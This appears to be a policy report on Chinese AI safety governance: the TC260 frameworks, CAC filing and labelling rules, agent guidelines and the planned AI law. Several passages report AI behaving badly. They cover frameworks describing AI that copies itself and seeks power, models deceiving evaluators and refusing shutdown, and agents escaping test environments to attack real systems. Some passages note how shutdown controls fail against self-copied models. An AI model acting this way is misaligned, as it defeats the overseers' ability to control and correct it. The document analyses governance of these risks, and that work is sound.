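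The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, responded on 13 September in a magazine that the CAC manages. He cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of vulnerabilities and complete complex attacks automatically, with "serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure". Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China or discuss China's own cyber operations.

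In an earlier article for the magazine, in September 2025, Chen wrote that the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity was that certain countries were suppressing its cyber technology industry and blocking its cooperation abroad (Jiang 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). A year later he repeated that complaint, but he also treated the capabilities of foreign AI models as a separate danger.

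The first of the six risks on Chen's list was that "hostile forces" would use generative AI to spread rumours and threaten China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". The second was cyberattacks. The others were espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and AI in war. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concluded that Chen saw AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

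China's intelligence chief did not write about extinction or slowing down, as an Agence France-Presse report in Shorouk News, *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, points out. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Bloomberg found no sign that the timing was deliberate.

Chen's proposals combined safety and self-reliance. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates him as calling innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He called for a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews and laws specific to AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also wanted more research on chips and software.

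Mythos is the clearest case so far of an American model changing what a Chinese leader said about AI risk. Rivalry does not explain all of the alarm, because governments on Washington's side reacted to the same capabilities. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four close partners, had warned that frontier models could transform cyber operations within months. Rivalry better explains the accusation that other countries hold China back and the conclusion that China needs its own chips.

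### Are these only formulas?

A sceptic could argue that these statements show little real commitment because so much of their language is repeated. The demand that AI be safe, reliable and controllable appears in Xi's speeches of both April 2025 and July 2026, as do the terms monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chen opened his article with a sentence from the April 2025 speech and told officials to study it and carry it out.

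Chinese officials also pass on instructions by repeating them. A minister who quotes Xi shows the authority for his own proposals, and Chen's monitoring platform is recognisably a version of the monitoring Xi asked for. The repeated phrases are therefore poor evidence either way, and changes in the wording are more useful.

In July 2024 the Central Committee called for supervision of AI without naming a danger. In January 2025 Ding warned about the race between countries rather than the technology itself. By July 2026 Xi was speaking of loss of control, and safety had risen from the fifth of six paragraphs at a Politburo session on industrial strategy to the second of four points at an international conference. The change of audience could explain part of this shift, but Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo in January 2026, before he used the term in front of foreigners.

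The order in which officials took up the issue also suggests that Xi's words are more than a slogan from the top. TC260 wrote about AI escaping human control in September 2024, almost two years before Xi spoke about it in public. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that list "operational loss of control" among the risks and require developers to get better at blocking improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xi seems to have adopted the language of specialists and regulators, which makes it more likely that someone persuaded the leadership of at least some of the risk.

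Neither of Xi's speeches, however, names a capability that would require a developer to stop, and China's ambition to develop AI did not weaken as the warnings grew sharper. Legislation has progressed least. Xi asked for faster work on AI laws in April 2025, a month after the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research". In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

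## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its 2025 revision

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's fullest official account of AI risks and how to prevent them. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024 and Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, both during the annual national cybersecurity week. Neither edition is binding. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024) calls the first "non-binding yet helpful guidance". *Update to China's AI framework* (MLex, 2024) reports that Gao Lin, who runs the cybersecurity coordination bureau at the regulator, the CAC, counted it among the government's "landmark achievements".

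The CAC guided the work on both editions. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of the second, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgements name the main government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Some of the companies that would have to follow the advice therefore helped to write it. Their engineers know what is technically possible, but the companies also have an interest in keeping the requirements loose.

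### What is in Framework 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) begins with principles that pull in different directions. They give development and security equal emphasis, put a priority on innovation, and make the prevention of risk the "starting point and ultimate goal". Nothing in them settles which aim gives way in a conflict. The rest of the text is a long set of lists:

| Part | Contents | Example |
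|---|---|---|
| Principles | 4 headings | Identify risks early and adjust measures quickly |
| Risk classes | 13 risks inherent in the technology, 13 from its use | Invented facts; help with weapons |
| Technical countermeasures | 21, grouped by type of risk | Keep weapons data out of training sets |
| Governance measures | 10 | Register systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity |
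| Guidelines by actor | 10 for developers, 10 for service providers, 9 for users in key sectors, 6 for the general public | Report safety incidents to the authorities |

Inherent risks come from defects in models, data and systems, such as opaque reasoning, bias and leaks. TC260 divides the risks of use into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The cyberspace and cognitive categories contain concerns that have long driven Chinese internet regulation, including false information, threats to "ideological security" and foreign "cognitive warfare". AI escaping human control is listed last of the 26 risks, after changing views on employment, fertility and education.

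One of the inherent risks comes directly from rivalry. TC260 warns that "certain countries" may use technology barriers and export restrictions to cut off chips, software and tools, an obvious reference to American policy. In English, this looks out of place in a list of safety risks beside hallucination and poisoned data, but the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. TC260 proposes an industrial policy in response, in which the country would diversify its suppliers, share technology under open-source terms and jointly develop AI chips and software.

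### What changed in 2025

*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the preface to Framework 2.0 attributes the revision to technical progress "beyond expectation". The preface mentions powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and small open models that made AI much easier to deploy. Chinese developers had released many of the open models, so TC260 was partly responding to China's success.

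The committee kept the overall structure but added a third class of risk. These "derivative" risks arise when a whole society adopts AI, even if each system works as intended. They include job losses, pressure on electricity, land and water, weaker independent learning, and emotional dependence on human-like chatbots. Framework 1.0 made only a vague remark about changing views on employment. Framework 2.0 bluntly predicts a "marked decline in demand for traditional labor", even though the government is promoting AI throughout the economy.

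The treatment of open-weight models changed in a similar way. In 2024, TC260 recommended open source as protection against foreign supply cuts. In 2025 it still discussed the benefits but also warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, though Framework 1.0 had already noted that a flaw in a foundation model spreads to every product built on it. The revision added the risk of deliberate misuse, but TC260 offered almost nothing against it. It proposed strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread, which would not stop a criminal from retraining a model that has no flaws.

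Framework 1.0 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Framework 2.0 explains that models learn basic weapons knowledge from their broad training data and that some can also retrieve outside documents while answering, both of which extremists and terrorists could exploit. English-language analysts usually call these CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) risks, but TC260's heading lists missiles instead of radiological weapons.

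Framework 2.0 also introduced a five-level scale for the severity of risks: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists three factors that determine the level: the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. A highly capable system that helps run a power grid would presumably rank well above a translation app with a few hundred users. Sheehan and Singer find the scale rather high-level and bureaucratic, and the drafters left each sector's regulators to adapt it.

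The intelligence factor may be the most important one for frontier AI, because a measure of capability could identify a dangerous model before a company deploys it. A regulator who looked only at use would miss that model. But the scale grades applications, and wide use raises the grade, so it suits a popular chatbot better than a laboratory's unreleased model.

Finally, TC260 reorganised the guidelines by stage of a system's life, from research to daily use, whereas the 2024 text organised them by type of actor. Some accounts exaggerate how much else was new. Geopolitechs cites the ability to return to an earlier version of a model as an example of added detail, and cooperation through the United Nations, the G20 and BRICS as a further step, but Framework 1.0 already included both. It also included the complaint channels and industry self-regulation that Geopolitechs credits to the revision.

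### Two versions of the loss-of-control sentence

Each edition describes AI's escape from human control in a single sentence. Broken into parts, the two compare as follows:

| Part of the sentence | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The fast development of AI | The future |
| Trigger | None beyond that development | A sudden "leap" in intelligence, beyond expectation |
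| Likelihood | Cannot be ruled out | Cannot be ruled out |
| What the AI does | Acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks external power | The same |
| Result | A risk that it competes with humans for control | The same |

The official English text of 2024 is more strongly worded than this, stating that "there is a risk" and describing AI "attempting to seize control from humans". The Straits Times, evidently following the Chinese text, reports that the committee only declined to rule the scenario out and wrote of competition for control. The Chinese text was hedged from the start, though the English versions alone might suggest that TC260 became more hesitant in 2025.

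The leap is therefore the one real addition. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, regulators can learn from tests and minor accidents and tighten the rules as they go. A sudden leap could happen between tests, so developers would need working controls before anyone had seen the danger. The sentence gives no possible cause for a leap or way to recognise one. It also lists self-awareness as a step, although an AI could acquire resources and copy itself without being aware of anything. Self-awareness is the hardest part of the scenario to turn into a standard because there is no accepted test for it in machines.

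In September 2026 TC260 gave a possible cause in the preface to Framework 3.0, the current edition. The committee wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn to optimise and recursively improve themselves. It called for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this development might exceed what humans can foresee and control. TC260 believes this trend has begun, whereas its sentences from 2024 and 2025 concern a hypothetical future.

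The Chinese term for loss of control is imprecise. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in the Chinese literature. The glossary distinguishes between a system ceasing to follow rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. TC260 uses the term more broadly. In Framework 1.0, it also covers systems in fields such as transport and medicine that fail because of improper use or an outside attack. In Framework 2.0, the weapons entry is headed "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", which refers to dangerous knowledge reaching people who might misuse it. Counting how often the phrase appears would therefore overstate Chinese officials' attention to AI that resists its operators.

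The new governing principle of Framework 2.0, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", is better evidence of attention. It joined four older principles on prudence, agile governance, coordination and openness. A supporting appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control, under which people should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages.

The CAC then published expert interpretations on its website that went further than the framework. In one, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. He called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance and listed humanity's long-term survival among the things to protect, alongside national security and social stability. The Straits Times reports that an interpretation on the same site mentions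 a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology also read the principle as a guard against risks to human survival. Sheehan and Singer quote him as saying that the revision had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations.

These commentaries are not the regulator's own position, and Wang works at a laboratory that studies frontier risks, so he had a professional reason to stress the passages about them. But the CAC decides what goes on its website. By publishing his commentary, it told the officials and companies that look there for guidance that human extinction is an acceptable subject in Chinese policy discussion. This is a modest change for an agency that built its authority on censoring content.

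### From the risk to the countermeasure

The gap between the risks TC260 warned about and the measures it proposed was widest in 2024. The framework that year classed loss of control as an ethical risk and listed two technical countermeasures for ethical risks. The first was for developers to filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The second was for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors to have efficient emergency controls. Only the second has any bearing on an AI that seeks power, and it does not apply to a model outside those sectors. A few guidelines elsewhere in the framework are more relevant. They call on developers to find reliable methods of alignment, which means making a system's behaviour match human values, and on users in key sectors to keep AI under human authorisation. None of these measures addresses self-replication or the acquisition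 of resources, the first two steps in TC260's scenario.

Framework 2.0 responds more directly by proposing "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer. A circuit breaker would stop a system automatically when it crossed some limit, and one-click control would let a person stop it at once. Both are sensible precautions against an agent that misbehaves on its operator's own servers, but they would work less well against the scenario in the classification. An AI that had already copied itself elsewhere would survive the shutdown of one copy, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that other people run. Someone would also have to decide what should trip a circuit breaker, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden network.

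Most of Framework 1.0's measures against weapons misuse depend on the company running the model itself. The framework tells developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training sets, remove functions that people might abuse, and improve their ability to trace what a system is used for. It also says service providers should reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse the product. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer trace users or cut them off, and filtering the training data is the main protection that remains.

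Framework 2.0 repeats the advice on training data almost word for word, but it also warns that models can retrieve weapons knowledge from outside sources. A model that never saw a dangerous document in training may still find it, summarise it and explain it to a beginner. Filtering training data would remove some background knowledge, but it cannot prevent this retrieval.

Both editions lack the detail a company would need to know whether it had complied. Framework 1.0 proposes registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacity reaches "a certain threshold", but gives no number. Much of the text on governance is phrased as "we should register" or "we should establish", without naming the ministry responsible. The measures have no deadlines, and there are no penalties for ignoring them. Neither edition specifies a test result, for example on help with a biological weapon, at which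 a developer must hold back a model.

The framework contains no penalties, but TC260 is a standards committee and cannot impose any. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is also only guidance, as Sheehan and Singer note. The lack of thresholds in TC260's framework is more significant, because standards committees ordinarily set measurable requirements. It therefore matters mainly if later standards set those thresholds.

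### How the framework becomes standards

TC260 quickly began turning the framework into standards. Four months after Framework 1.0, it drafted the map of current and planned standards, which included loss of control. Ten days after Framework 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert this kind of guidance into binding standards and regulations much faster than the United States would. By October 2025, however, the standards TC260 had completed from the plan included those on labelling AI-generated content, where the CAC already had rules and experience. There was no comparable base for standards on extreme risks.

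The committee expanded its capacity in 2026. On 20 March it announced a working group for AI safety standards, WG9, and invited organisations to join, according to Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations met in Shanghai in mid-May to discuss 16 proposed national standards. A government that wanted only a document to show abroad would hardly need so much expert time. It is unclear from these figures how many of the 16 proposals concern frontier risks.

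The clearest progress has been on AI agents. An April 2026 proposal on how agents process data would apply the same security requirements to an agent's summaries and stored memories as to the original data, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026). In high-impact settings such as critical infrastructure, it would require "human dual verification where necessary". China has also issued a standard on the identity of agents, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary. Officials have begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would be the most demanding step. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

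Framework 3.0 gives these efforts a common plan in a new appendix on managing the risks of agents. OhmyNews compares the appendix's approach to personnel management. An agent receives its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves its high-risk actions, and its operator withdraws its credentials when it goes out of service. This approach is considerably more practical than the 2024 text. Framework 3.0 also discusses models that deceived their evaluators and refused instructions to shut down. Permissions limit what an agent can do whether it misbehaves because of a bug, an attack or a goal of its own, so TC260 does not have to decide how likely agents are to act on their own goals.

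Agents probably came first because their failures are already visible. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models that escape from isolated test environments and attack real systems. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the model platform Hugging Face, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a British test environment's barriers. Since one case involved an American developer and the other a Chinese one, the warning can be explained without reference to rivalry between the two countries.

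Progress on weapons risks is harder to see. None of the agent standards sets a threshold for unacceptable help with biological weapons or specifies tests to measure such help. In late 2026, the closest thing to a binding standard on frontier risk was the unfinished standard on agents. It may cover some forms of loss of control, but it was not designed for chatbots that answer terrorists' questions about weapons.

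### For readers abroad or at home

TC260 presents all three editions as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi's 2023 proposal for international rules, and published each in Chinese and English. Framework 1.0 calls for a global AI institution under the United Nations and a stronger voice for developing countries. The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* presented Framework 2.0 to foreign readers under the title *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin 2025). ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman cited the framework on 15 September 2026, one day after the release of Framework 3.0, when journalists asked about American warnings on AI.

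Even so, Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 released Framework 2.0 at a Chinese cybersecurity event, while the government saved a different initiative, on spreading AI through other countries' economies, for the United Nations meetings a week later. The text also assigns work to Chinese ministries and standards bodies, which they have started. The yearly schedule weakens any claim that an edition was timed to answer Washington. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) places the release of Framework 3.0 at the opening of the same annual event as Framework 2.0, although it also came two days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development and shortly before Xi met Trump.

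Geopolitechs also suggests a bureaucratic motive. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC became cautious about new binding regulation, and the yearly framework lets it keep its influence over AI through TC260. This motive could explain the framework even if the CAC had no fear of AI or ambitions abroad. It also fits the documents themselves, which are broad enough for the CAC to claim a role in many topics and soft enough to avoid conflict with the ministries that promote growth.

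China would probably have written a similar framework even without its rivalry with the United States. The American standards institute produced comparable guidance while the United States led in AI, and TC260 had already raised the risks of deception, self-replication and weapons in its February 2024 technical document on chatbots, which it wrote for Chinese companies. An English translation is cheap and would have appealed anyway to a government seeking influence abroad. The rivalry is much easier to see in particular passages. OhmyNews reports that Framework 3.0 still classes foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk and that its principles for trustworthy AI now include a right not to be forced to take sides.

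## Binding rules on algorithms, generated content and labels

TC260's framework is voluntary for Chinese AI companies, but the CAC's rules are legally binding. Since 2022 the CAC has issued rules for news feeds, then deepfakes, chatbots and, most recently, AI companions. It reused tools from the older rules in the newer ones. For example, a registry first used for news feeds is now part of the process for deciding which chatbots can be released to the public.

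### From news feeds to chatbots

The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since 1 March 2022, cover software that picks what people see in a news app, a video feed or an online shop, as well as systems that assign orders to delivery riders. Companies must let users switch off personal recommendations, must not use customers' data to overcharge them, and must promote what the provisions call mainstream values. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must register the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch and include its own risk assessment. The CAC published the first 30 registry entries in August 2022, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

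The deep-synthesis provisions took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the official term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify their users' identities, keep logs and label anything that could mislead the public. They must also use the same registry. Editing another person's face or voice requires that person's consent.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They require chatbots to uphold "socialist core values" and forbid them to incite subversion, damage the national image or spread false information. Other articles cover lawful training data, discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and children who become dependent on a service. None of them mentions weapons of mass destruction or loss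 of control.

### How a chatbot gets through filing

A start-up that wants to open a chatbot to the public must assess its safety and file the chatbot with the CAC. TC260's technical document of February 2024 sets out how to test it.

1. The company chooses a model. If it builds on another company's model, that model must already be on the CAC's list, which in practice excludes ChatGPT and other foreign models.
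2. It checks its training data. It may not use a source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful, and it samples the data again after collection.
3. It compiles at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and three banks of test questions.
4. It runs the tests and writes up the results.
5. It applies to the CAC's provincial office and gives officials access to the model, so that they can check its performance themselves. According to Concordia AI, the provincial office and the national regulator must both approve.
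6. The CAC adds the chatbot to its public list, and the company can launch.

The February 2024 document sets these thresholds:

| Test | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | – | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | – | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers on 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
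| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

All the bank and sample sizes are minimums. A national standard adapted from the document took effect in November 2025, and some of its numbers may differ.

Of the 31 risks, eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest are mostly commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. A companion standard on training data, finalised in April 2025, uses a similarly broad concept of safety. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation of the draft, that concept includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule.

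But the CAC does not want chatbots that refuse everything. The last row of the table covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, on which a cautious developer might otherwise block every question. In the document's first draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), TC260 also told companies to use more foreign-language training data. Both requirements make a censored model more useful.

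The pass marks suit content moderation much better than extreme risks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That is tolerable if the answers are rude or politically awkward, because one such answer does little damage. But if the questions ask for help with a biological weapon, even one correct answer to the wrong person could be too many. A model that gave such help on one question in 100 would fail only about three questions in a sample of 300, and the refusal test allows 15.

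Filing can delay a product's release. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. Concordia AI says the procedure resembles a licensing regime, although it is called "filing".

Approvals soon sped up. The CAC had approved 64 services by the end of 2023, and it added 238 in 2024, bringing the total to 302. According to its notices, the total passed 600 in November 2025. Apps that connect to a model already on the list go through a lighter registration, which the CAC counts separately. The filing requirement has not stopped hundreds of AI services from launching in China, but the totals don't show how strict the process is because the CAC does not publish refusals.

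### Visible labels and hidden metadata

The labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and turned a general duty in the deep-synthesis rules into detailed requirements. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text, a spoken notice or a mark on an image. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata with a statement that AI generated the content, the name of the company that provided the service and a reference number for the content.

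Social media platforms check the metadata when somebody uploads a file, and they sort AI content by how certain they are:

- If the metadata identifies the file as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers so.
- If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated.
- If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it marks the file as suspected AI content.

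Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months.

Labels help people recognise fake videos and help the police trace them to the service that made them. They would be less useful against someone running an open-weight model at home, who can switch the labels off and has no provider keeping records. Labels also don't limit what a model can do.

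The State Council released the "AI+" plan in the last week of August 2025, days before the labelling measures took effect, according to IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls out AI labeling law*. The plan targets a penetration rate above 70 percent for new AI devices and agents by 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Labels hardly conflict with that goal, because they cost little and people may use AI more readily if they can tell when they are dealing with it.

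### The additions of 2026

The amended Cybersecurity Law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, said the revision would address the challenges AI brings to the online environment and promote its "healthy and orderly development" (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). The new article on AI mainly gives tasks to the state, so it is less strict than the headline of Singh's *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* makes it sound. Companies are more likely to notice the higher fines for breaching existing duties, which now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious network security failures.

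The CAC next addressed AI companions, publishing draft rules on 27 December 2025 for services that imitate a human personality. Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) reports that providers would have to tell users they are talking to AI at login and again every two hours, or when users show signs of overdependence. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide, and a security assessment once a service had one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before that date, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents, so the rules did affect what companies offered.

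The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, which the CAC issued with the NDRC and the industry ministry, come closest to addressing frontier risk. They list data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and "operational loss of control" as risks, and Xi later echoed the last of these in speeches. The Standard reports that under the guidelines, users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say. Chinese standards also let developers commission third-party safety assessments. Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not, according to The Straits Times.

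Guidelines normally carry no penalties of their own, although English-language reports say these ones "require" the steps. Developers must get better at blocking improper behaviour, but the guidelines set no minimum level, so a company could comply by improving very little. The tests would have to come from the planned mandatory standard on agent safety.

### Campaigns, penalties and courts

The CAC enforces its rules mainly through campaigns. In April 2025 it began a national campaign against AI misuse. The targets included services that had skipped filing and apps that "undress" people in photographs. The CAC reported that by June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and dealt with 3,700 accounts.

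Local offices act against individual companies. In June 2025 the Shanghai office announced penalties against generative AI websites that had refused to correct violations. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law recent developments* (2025) calls these the first publicly disclosed formal penalties against Chinese AI firms under the interim measures and the deep-synthesis provisions. Some services had skipped the safety assessment or lacked safeguards against forbidden content. One website had cloned a user's voice without consent, and another could produce instructions for exposing people's private information. Three companies had resumed services without approval after officials ordered them offline. The office summoned those companies, ordered them to fix the problems and opened investigations.

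The Shanghai case shows that the regulator can take a service down and will check whether it stays down. But the offences were pornography, privacy violations and missing paperwork, and the companies were small enough to ignore a first order. The CAC is not known to have stopped a leading model because of a dangerous capability.

Courts also put some pressure on companies. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued its first rules on AI disputes, 24 articles that apply existing law to new facts. A developer or provider is liable only if it was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges consider how autonomous the system is, which risks the company could foresee and what precautions it took. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) counted more than sixty publicly reported AI cases by August.

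This gives developers a reason to test their models and keep records of the tests. The court also limited product liability to AI in a physical form, such as a robot or a self-driving car, so a person harmed by a chatbot will usually have to prove fault. In disputes over training data, the burden of proof shifts partly to the developer, which must produce its sources and training records if it denies infringement.

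A draft policy of November 2026 would further protect AI companies from liability. The National Data Administration proposed that taking "reasonable and necessary measures" could count as grounds for reducing or removing liability, provided that the company had also followed the law, according to etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). This could reward good precautions, but it could also let companies avoid liability by taking only a list of minimum measures. The outcome depends on whether officials define "reasonable" for frontier models or require only filters for forbidden text.

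### What the rules can do about frontier risk

Some of the CAC's procedures would help against frontier risk, although it did not write its rules with that in mind. The regulator knows who offers chatbots to the public, sees the models before launch and can order a service offline. Identity checks and logs make it easier to trace a user who asks for help with an attack. Few governments have a procedure as easy to extend as the CAC's filing process. If the leadership decided to test models for biological weapons risks, the CAC could add a fourth bank of questions without waiting for a new law.

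The largest gap in the interim measures is that they do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could train a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos, use it internally for a year and sell it only abroad without filing. The escapes from test environments in 2026 make this exemption more worrying, because a check before public launch may come too late for a model that breaks out during testing. The CAC can close a chatbot, but this has no effect on weights that the developer has already published.

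Rules on research ethics cover some of the exempted work. The draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which the industry ministry (MIIT) wrote with the CAC, the NDRC and others, requires companies, universities and other organisations that create AI to set up an ethics committee or hire one. The committee must confirm that the technology does not endanger human life or undermine the Party-led social order. The government issued a final trial version in April 2026. The measures matter because they apply while developers are still building a model. Their weakness is that the committee works for the organisation whose project it reviews, and that organisation may want the model finished quickly.

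Even a strict test before launch can catch only the problems its designers know to look for. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, warned at a forum in December 2026 that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who directs a state-backed institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting, which would help regulators deal with failures that the test questions did not cover.

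### The unfinished AI law

A general AI law could close the gap for research and internal use. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on one, and a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a proposal that August. In DigiChina's discussion of the proposal, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI describes its main tool, a "negative list" of AI that nobody could develop or release without a government permit. Developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, would also need a yearly report from a body with mostly outside members. The proposal addressed frontier risk much more directly than the interim measures did, but it did not specify which capabilities belonged on the list.

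Officials became less interested in an AI law before it was dropped from official plans. According to Concordia AI, an official in the legislature signalled in July 2024 that lawmaking on AI would be gradual and would rely on flexible use of existing rules. MLex (2025) reported that by May 2025 only a phrase about AI's "healthy development" was left in the State Council's agenda.

Zhang Linghan, a leading scholar of AI law, denied that this was a retreat. In comments translated by Geopolitechs, she argued that the new wording allowed the government to coordinate a general law with narrower laws on data, algorithms and particular uses. She pointed out that the Stamp Tax Law had also been missing from some yearly plans but still passed. China's personal information law is a less encouraging precedent. A team of scholars drafted a version in 2005, but no such law was in force until 2021, and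 little of the draft was visible in its text.

Some legislators wanted to go faster. In March 2025 Quan Heng and other deputies proposed a law that would sort AI into four categories close to those in the European Union's AI Act: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that need transparency and low-risk systems. They also asked for more research funding and a strategy for international competition, so even supporters of a strict law presented it as help for Chinese industry.

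The subject returned in 2026, with one official after another promising speed:

- On 9 March the head of the legislature's standing committee, Zhao Leji, promised more research on AI legislation (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026)).
- Around the same time, the justice minister, He Rong, said that research on such laws would accelerate.
- On 11 May the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" for AI.
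- Later that month a vice-minister of justice, Wu Zeng, repeated the promise at a press conference (Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)).

The State Council made its promise in the preface to its yearly plan. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the plan lists 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature and another 28 in preparation. Neither list includes an AI law. In the preface, the State Council also promises legislation to protect computing power and supply chains, where the effect of rivalry is easier to see than in any provision on chatbots.

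The NDRC gave the fullest description so far on 3 November 2026, when Wang Ruomeng, deputy director of its innovation and high technology department, said China would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law and set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system (Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026)). Developers and operators should disclose safety risks, accidents and vulnerabilities, as the Korean broadcaster SBS reported in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (2026). Standards that cover development could apply to a model long before filing does. Disclosure could warn other companies of a failure before they repeat it.

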